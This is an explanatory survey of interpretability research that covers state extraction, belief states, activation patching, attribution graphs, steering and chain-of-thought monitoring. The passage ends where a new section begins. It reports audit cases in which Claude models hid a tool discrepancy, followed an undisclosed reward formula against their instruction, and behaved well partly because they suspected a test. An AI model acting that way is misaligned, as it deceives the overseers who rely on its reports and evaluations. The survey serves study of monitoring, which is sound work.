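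Clustering limits the number of states to k. The investigator records the vectors that the network reaches on a sample of strings, groups nearby ones into k clusters, and replaces each vector with its cluster's label. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) calls the resulting sequence of labels for a run an abstract trace. Counting how often each label follows another gives the transition table. The method assumes that nearby vectors behave alike, and the investigator has to choose k.

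Weiss and colleagues point out that both methods fix the groups in advance and cannot detect that a group is too coarse. Their own method begins with a single group and checks it against the network:

1. A standard learning algorithm, L*, proposes an automaton after asking the network to classify chosen strings.
2. The software compares the proposal with a second automaton, built from the current grouping of state vectors.
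3. If the two disagree about a string, the software runs that string through the network.
4. If the proposal was wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. If the grouping was wrong, two vectors in one group must lead to different answers after the same continuation, so the software splits the group.

Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. On networks that had learned random 10-state automata, the extracted versions agreed with the network on about 99.9 per cent of strings 1,000 symbols long. On a network trained to recognise balanced brackets, the method reached a nesting depth of eight, while clustering, with up to 100 clusters, produced only automata that almost worked for brackets nested three deep.

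Checking the extracted automaton against the network can be useful even when extraction fails. One network trained to recognize email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within five seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, the best automaton had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings, perhaps because no small automaton describes what the network had learned.

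An automaton can predict every answer a network gives without matching the network's internal organisation. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) argues that the states of trained recurrent networks correspond to a version of the smallest correct automaton in which some states are merged. Matching outputs are therefore only indirect evidence about the network's internal states.

### Abstract state models of language models

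Later tokens in a transformer can draw on the keys and values of every earlier position, so no single vector carries everything forward. Two runs with the same activation at one layer and position can therefore continue differently. Anyone who builds a state model from one layer is assuming that whatever the model leaves out has little effect.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) applied the L* algorithm to BERT-like transformers, but only on formal languages. For models that generate ordinary text, researchers usually build a Markov chain instead, a table of the probabilities of moving between states. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) compresses activations to a few dimensions, divides them into a grid or clusters, and uses the resulting sequences of states to detect false statements. In *LUNA* (2023), Song, Xie and colleagues scored each abstract state by how well the language model behaved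 there. Their best AUC for detecting adversarial attacks was 0.83, but results across the 180 settings they tried depended heavily on how they compressed and divided the activations.

The graph of states depends on the layer, the length of a step, the clustering method and the training checkpoint, which *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) calls the node-stability problem. An auditor who reports that a model "entered state 4" should therefore check that a similar state also appears under other settings.

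Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, tested their states more thoroughly than most. They split written reasoning into sentences, took the activation at each sentence's last token and compressed it to a short vector z. Their model assumes that each sentence belongs to one of K hidden regimes, and that each regime has its own rule for how z changes:

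z(t+1) = A(s) z(t) + b(s) + noise, where s is the regime at sentence t

An algorithm estimates the rules, the transition table and the sequence of regimes together, and a penalty on extra parameters determines K.

One check is whether the current regime is enough to predict the next. If there are two regimes and each persists from one sentence to the next with probability 0.8, the chance of being in the same regime two sentences later should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the traces show 0.75 instead, earlier history still matters and the transition table is incomplete. In models trained to reason, the two-step frequencies matched the predicted values much better than they did in shuffled sequences. The results were more mixed for the base models from which these models were built.

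The compression method might itself create persistent regimes, because it learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. When Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on pairs of sentences that were not neighbours, the differences between reasoning and base models remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Randomly reassigning the regimes also made the next vector much harder to predict. This result supports the fitted description, but the test changed nothing inside the language model, so it is not evidence that the model uses the regimes.

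Some regimes have recognisable roles. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds some clusters that mostly start a chain of reasoning by setting up the problem and others that mostly end it. Regimes can also help predict success. Harrasse and colleagues generated the first quarter of four answers, scored them partly by how long they had spent in regimes associated with failure, and continued the best one. This beat a majority vote over complete answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. The score also used other signals from the activations, so the gain isn't due to the regimes alone.

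### Board positions and permutations

Researchers have to interpret clusters after finding them. Another approach is to choose a task in which the true state is known at every step and look for that state in the activations.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reconstructed the board states behind a model's predictions in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. Othello-GPT, a small transformer, received only lists of moves and learned to predict legal ones. A non-linear probe could recover the board position from the model's activations with high accuracy, although linear probes did poorly. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board.

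*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, not as black or white. "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, so a probe for colour would have to reverse its answer on every second move, which a weighted sum cannot do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked.

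A disc that keeps its colour still switches from "mine" to "yours" between one move and the next. An investigator who compared the raw readings of successive states would therefore conclude that most of the board had changed, when the move had flipped only a few discs.

Finding the board in Othello-GPT's activations does not explain how the model gets from one position to the next. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies that question with permutations. A model receives a series of reshuffles of three or five objects and has to give the order after each one. If the objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and swapping the last two then gives BCA. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 reshuffles, trained models on 90 per cent of them and analysed the models on the rest. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model with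 12 layers.

Every model the researchers analysed in detail showed signs of one of two mechanisms. The researchers found no evidence of the obvious method, applying one reshuffle per layer, which would let 12 layers cover only about 12 of the 100 reshuffles. They also found no evidence of a method that computes the whole answer in a fixed number of layers.

In the associative mechanism, each layer doubles the number of reshuffles the model has combined. At the eighth position, the first layer combines reshuffles 7 and 8, the second combines 5 to 8, and the third combines all eight. Seven layers are enough for 128 reshuffles. In the parity-associative mechanism, early layers work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Later layers find the rest of the answer by the same doubling.

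Probes helped to distinguish parity models from associative models. In both, the share of final orders that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In parity models, a probe could also read from early layers whether the final order was odd or even. With three objects, a probe on about the second layer of these models gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if knowing odd or even had narrowed the six possible orders to three. Parity models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd reshuffles. With three objects, the clearest such head did so at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

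Associative and parity models were both almost perfect up to a cut-off length, usually close to that of the training sequences, and much less accurate beyond it. Li and colleagues defined the cut-off as the length at which accuracy fell below 98 per cent. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Parity models could still correctly classify a reordering as odd or even at lengths where they no longer got the order itself right. Changing the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned, so an auditor can't assume that two similar models track a state in the same way.

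With the associative mechanism, the model computes the order after eight reshuffles from the order after four and the combined effect of the next four. It doesn't use the order after seven. A table that derives each order from the previous one and the latest reshuffle would therefore predict every output correctly but misdescribe what caused it.

Li and colleagues caution that their evidence is consistent with these mechanisms but does not prove them, and that models may track situations in ordinary language differently. Many practical tasks may also be easier than tracking permutations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how updates work, from values that never change once written, to values that later ones replace, to unrestricted interactions. Five-object permutations belong to the hardest class, while tracking the latest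 contents of a file mostly involves replacement.

### Belief states

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, but a model predicting text often has to infer things from incomplete evidence, such as whether a writer is being sarcastic. The best it can do is keep a probability for each possibility and update these probabilities with every token. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

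Consider a source with two hidden states, A and B. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise "0". After each symbol it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules, but sees only the symbols, would update as follows:

| Event | Calculation | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 |
| Source emits "1" | 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.800 |
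| Source may switch | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.740 |
| Source emits "1" | 0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) | 0.919 |
| Source may switch | 0.919 × 0.9 + 0.081 × 0.1 | 0.835 |
| Source emits "0" | 0.835 × 0.2 / (0.835 × 0.2 + 0.165 × 0.8) | 0.559 |

The second "1" raises the belief in A from 0.74 to about 0.92, and the "0" that follows lowers it to 0.56. The table records the state after each input and how far that input moved it.

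Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, combine the symbol and the possible switch in one formula:

b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

Here b is the list of beliefs, and T(x) gives the probability of emitting x and moving from each state to each state, including itself. The rows of T(1) are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by T(1) gives (0.37, 0.13), which rescales to (0.74, 0.26).

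The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from sources like this one, calculated the correct beliefs for each sequence, and fitted a linear map from activations h to beliefs:

b ≈ Wh + c

This works like a linear probe, except that the target is a probability rather than a yes-or-no label. Suppose each activation had three numbers and the fitted map for state A was 0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂ + 0.1h₃ + 0.3. An activation of (1, 0.5, 0.4) after the first "1" would give 0.74, and one of (1.2, 0.5, 0.35) after the second would give 0.835. Both match the beliefs in the table after the possible switch.

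When a source has three hidden states, each set of beliefs about them is a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, the correct beliefs form a fractal, and a map from the transformer's 64-number activations reproduced it closely. The pattern appeared gradually during training and held up on activations the researchers had not used to fit the map. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which sequences, the points collapsed to the centre, so the map was not forcing the data into the expected shape.

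A second source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The model was therefore keeping information that was useful only for later predictions. No single layer held all of this information, so the researchers had to combine the activations of every layer to recover it. An investigator who saved only the last layer's activations would have missed much of it.

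Shai, Marzen and colleagues did not test whether the models used these representations. A later paper, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), gives evidence that attention performs a partial version of the update on many tokens in parallel. As with permutations, a transformer may arrive at the right sequence of states without computing each state from the one before it.

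### From toy sources to ordinary text

These experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Ordinary language involves many hidden variables, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as variables are added. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested how models represent five independent sources combined into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each source separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained model used about 10, with a separate subspace for each source. This is encouraging for tracing, because an investigator could read one variable without decoding the rest. But models also tended towards this arrangement early in training when the sources were not independent, and so lost some information about how the sources were related.

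In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a model wrote ordinary-looking text while software nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the software switched only between neighbours. A new 110-million-parameter model, trained only on the text, learned to track which direction was active. A linear map identified the direction for 57.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere still scored about 52 per cent on the same documents, so most of the success came from recognising the current direction rather than knowing which was likely to come next.

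There is less evidence from large models trained on real text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features arranged like beliefs and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the features' combined position predicted the next token better than any single feature did, which was true of none of the three control groups. Changing the activations gave a positive result for only one of these five. That group seemed to represent whether a text was in the first, second or third person, although its representation of the second person was hard to confirm. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

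Pretrained models can also form beliefs about artificial sources described only by examples in the prompt. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found simple linear representations that affected the models' predictions, but no single algorithm explained the behaviour across all sources and lengths. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.2 estimated a normal distribution from sample numbers, and its beliefs lay along curved surfaces. A linear map of such beliefs may therefore be accurate only in some regions.

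### Long conversations and agent runs

Standard sparse autoencoders treat every token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that this ignores how concepts persist and accumulate in a text. Its method splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new, which could help an investigator find the input that changed a state. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of features to stay similar across nearby tokens, while the others can vary with individual words. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale.

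All of these methods assume that a feature keeps the same meaning throughout a run, which may not always hold. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that told the model to answer with the opposite of the truth, so that the probe would not simply detect what the model was about to say. They then replayed conversations, including one in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. On questions about the conversation's subject, the probe came to rate factual answers as less factual than false ones.

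Scores for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. An auditor who checked the probe with such questions during a long run would find nothing wrong, even though the probe was misleading on the subject of the run. The checks need to include questions with known answers about that subject. A science-fiction story that the prompt presented as a story had a much weaker effect, so length alone does not explain the reversal.

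Tracing is harder in agent runs, in which a model uses tools over many steps. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports that models make more use of deeper layers as a run goes on, so a layer that works well for tracing at the start may be a poor choice later. Harrasse and colleagues state that they do not claim their regimes apply to tool use or long-term planning.

A low error rate in reading states also has a large effect on a reconstructed sequence. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and switches between two states 10 times, and a probe identifies the state correctly 95 per cent of the time. The probe will misread about 10 steps. Each isolated error creates two false changes, one into the wrong state and one back, so the sequence could show 20 false changes alongside the 10 real ones.

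The transition table can remove many of these errors. If each state persists with probability 0.95, a single odd reading between two long stretches of the other state is 19 times more likely to be a mistake than a real change:

(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 19

Two odd readings in a row are equally likely to be measurement errors or a real change of state, and three are more likely to be a real change. But smoothing the readings on this basis would erase a real state that lasted only one step, which is long enough for an agent to delete a file. Investigators should therefore keep the unsmoothed readings and look closely at any odd one that coincides with a consequential action.

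## Testing which internal states produced an output

The permutation experiments showed that a reconstructed sequence of states can match every output of a model and still be wrong about what caused them. Investigators therefore test a reconstruction by intervening on the states. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that neural networks are unusually convenient for such experiments, because the investigator knows every connection and can intervene as often as necessary.

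### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The investigator saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
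3. **Patched run.** The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the software overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

The usual measure is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before the softmax. The investigator then calculates how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch closes:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

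If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the result is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, meaning the patch restored three quarters of the preference for "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the relevant information is. The results need not add up to 1, because a later activation may already include the effect of an earlier one, so both can score 0.75.

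The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that pairing the Colosseum prompt with one about the Louvre locates information about the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates information about the language. The experiment does not detect components that respond the same way to both prompts. In the loan case, the investigator could pair the refused application with a copy that has a different postcode and that the model approves. If patching an activation from the refused application into the model's run on the copy changes the approval to a refusal, that activation carries an effect of the postcode. The experiment would not test the effect of income, because income is the same in both applications.

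The direction of the patch matters too. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that both feed into a third:

| How the two components combine | Restore one in the corrupted run | Corrupt one in the clean run |
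|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | no effect | answer lost |
| Either one is enough | answer restored | no effect |

An auditor who patches in only one direction could therefore clear a component that matters.

The measure can also give credit to a patch that only damages the model. If the damage leaves the model with no preference between the two cities, the difference rises from −2 to 0 and the formula gives 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch restored no knowledge of Paris. Checking the two cities' scores separately would expose this. Probabilities are a less reliable measure, because adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

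Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its starting vectors instead of changing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. A group of middle layers looked two to five times as important with noise as with changed words. On another task, noise gave a negative score to an attention head that was helpful according to other evidence. They recommend changing the words because noise can push the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce.

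### Backup pathways and null results

A patch that leaves the output unchanged is weak evidence that the patched component is unimportant, because other components may make up for its loss. Researchers first described this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The model completes the sentence with "Mary" using a few attention heads that copy the name. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy it.

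McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each layer in turn, removing its contribution by replacing its output with its output on unrelated prompts. Ablating most layers did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution to the answer would have done, although they had expected at least as much. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of what the ablation had removed.

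*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to calculate the compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up about 0.3.

Suppose one head in the loan model uses the postcode to add 2 points to the score for refusal, which ends up 1 point above the score for approval. Ablating the head would reverse the decision if no other components compensated. If they made up 70 per cent of the loss, the refusal score would fall by 0.6 points and the loan would still be refused. An auditor who checked only the decision would wrongly conclude that the head had no influence on it.

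The compensating components may not be responding to the damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are counterweights, which oppose the main signal all the time. Ablation removes the signal, and the opposition disappears with it. They studied four open models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

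E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with an own contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5 contributes −1 in the normal run, so it opposes the verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes 0.5, which looks like a repair to anyone who compares only those two runs. Of 81 later components, 68 responded linearly to the signal's dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range.

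Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. An earlier study concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. In GPT-2 small, however, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach were also counterweights.

Under either account, an investigator can learn more by disabling several components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small without knowing in advance which they are. Disabling the eight heads the method ranked highest had the same effect as disabling the documented backups.

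### From features to attribution graphs

Patching alone does not reveal what an activation represents, and examining individual neurons often doesn't help, because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoder features are usually easier to interpret, but they describe a state at one point and don't explain how the model computes one state from another.

A transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the input h of a layer's feed-forward part and predicts the output:

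z = f(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂

The function f sets most entries of z to zero, and the few that remain are the active features. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises using many features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. They build a graph as follows:

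1. They replace the model's feed-forward parts with the transcoder's features. The result is a replacement model.
2. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt.
3. They fix the attention weights and the rescaling of vectors at their values in the original run. The influence of one feature on another is then linear.
4. They draw each active feature as a node. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value a(s) × w(s,t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s,t) is the strength of all the direct paths from s to t.
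5. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.7 from error terms. Its total input is 3.0, and the 23 per cent that comes from error terms has no interpretation.

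The error terms ensure that the graph's output matches the model's exactly on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model led to the same top token as the original model on only 50 per cent of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was more than 80 per cent confident, so the test was fairly demanding.

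### How much the graphs explain

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". Another path ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

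A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked the graph against the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from these successes, but even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

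The share is low partly because the method treats attention as fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. When the model was prompted for the opposite of "small", the "antonym" features acted partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the method could not detect this.

A graph can also show the wrong steps to the right answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. In a real model, a graph with this fault might show a direct link from Dallas to Austin when the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. Interventions on the original model are the main protection against such errors.

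Since 2025, researchers have extended the method to more models and made it easier to use. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, computes graphs and runs the follow-up interventions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the technique to a model that also processes images.

Other work examines whether transcoders are necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier result that favours features. About 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that only one of two kinds of transcoder outperformed the model's own neurons at equal numbers of active units in the practical range of 10 to 100. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so using all of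 them leaves no error.

Anthropic also used a graph in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The graph supported this, because an "ends in 91" feature, active since the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The NLA explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

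### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme in advance. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to pick "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

Instead, the graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had activated the two candidate words. The researchers then ran several tests:

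- They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the last word when they did it at the line break, and had no effect at any other token.
- They made a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the second line. The "rabbit" features contributed to it by promoting comparisons. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model moved towards a phrase that suited "habit".
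- They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases, often after rewriting the whole line. "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

These results are strong for the poems in which the researchers found such features, about half of those they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

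In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA in place of the graph. The explanation of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the NLA's reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and took the difference:

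Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then steered the model by adding this difference to the activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may have its main effect at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or survive the reconstruction only in part.

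An edit that inserts "mouse" many times might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 to give an odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference at a single token of the formula. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. Because the edit did not change the requested number, the result is better evidence that the activation represented the reward and that the model used it.

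Smaller models seem to plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if a representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had features for "accountant", and suppressing such planning features made it less likely to write "an". In couplets, steering towards a different rhyme succeeded about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models, but the words before the rhyme did not fit the new ending any better than the original words did. The models had information about the rhyme in advance but made little use of it when composing the line. A probe that detected the rhyme could not have distinguished this from full planning.

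### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting a test

Steering can also test why a model behaves well. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examines whether the model's good conduct in safety tests depended on recognising them as tests. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the model never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but in more than 80 per cent of them it said it suspected a test.

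The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some were sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations. The researchers computed others from the difference in activations between paired sentences, one describing a scenario as fictional and the other describing the same scenario as real. They then steered the model away from these directions while it worked through the scenarios.

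The model mentioned tests less often, and steering along some directions made it misbehave. The rate of misaligned actions peaked at 8 to 9 per cent and stayed between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings. Steering along random directions reduced neither the model's stated suspicion nor its good behaviour. This control matters because adding any large vector can disrupt a model, which might make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests.

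The smaller increases are hard to interpret. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent trials without a lapse. A rate of 2 or 3 per cent after steering is therefore not clearly different from the original zero, but a rate of 8 or 9 per cent is. The comparison with random directions also does not show what else the chosen directions represent. Steering away from "fictional", for instance, might change the model's estimate of the stakes in a scenario as well as its estimate of whether the scenario is a test.

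At its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11 per cent of cases. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and they did not take the result as evidence of scheming. But the experiment showed that the original score of zero depended partly on the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so the score was a poor guide to how the model would act without that suspicion. Running this check required access to the model's activations.

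Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far seen "only modest behavioral effects".

### Models built to be readable

Developers could instead build models whose internal states are easier to interpret from the start, for example by labelling those states. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, the network first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing and the shape of its beak, and then predicts the species from those predictions alone. A user can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes, without needing a separate tool to interpret the state. On a bird identification test, one version was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for an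 ordinary network.

That is a small drawback, but the approach requires someone to list the relevant concepts and label examples of them. This is feasible for birds and perhaps for loan applications, but much harder for a general chatbot. The network can also encode extra information in the exact values of its concept scores, so the labels no longer describe everything that influences the answer.

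Another option is to make the connections sparse. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which almost all the weights were zero, so that each neuron interacted with only a few others. The circuits they found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well. One circuit, which determines whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark, was small enough to follow by hand. But the researchers estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same capability, which rules out the approach for the largest systems for now.

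The case for accepting this tradeoff depends on how hard ordinary models are to interpret. Henry cites an essay in which the interpretability company Goodfire claims that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire's figures come from preliminary audits, and its only graph of a trillion-parameter model covers a hand-picked part of it.

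## Written reasoning as a partial record of internal state

Most leading AI models already do some of their computation in a form people can read. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which may run to thousands of words. An auditor can easily store this text and read it without a probe or a lens. Its value as evidence depends on how much of the computation behind the answer was done in the text.

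### Why long calculations pass through text

Every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so written reasoning carries state forward. A model has to rely on this when a calculation needs more sequential steps than the model has layers. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and a 32-layer model completes one step per layer. A single pass covers 32 steps, so the model needs at least seven passes in sequence, and tokens have to carry the intermediate results from each pass to the next.

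In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a model's written reasoning as a form of working memory. They argue that a transformer must use it for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can normally understand it because models learn to write from human language.

The number of steps a task needs isn't always obvious. The permutation models described earlier could combine 100 reshuffles in about seven layers, although a person would probably work through them one at a time. An agent can also keep intermediate results outside its reasoning, such as in a file, a tool call or the opening lines of its answer, and a log that omits these is missing part of the state.

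Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model needs to write from reasoning that it tends to write. For example, a model planning complicated sabotage may need to write some of the plan down. But when a model adds 7 and 5, it may have the answer before it writes "7 plus 5 is 12". In that case the sentence is accurate, but the model would have reached 12 even if the sentence had been wrong.

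### Removing and altering the reasoning

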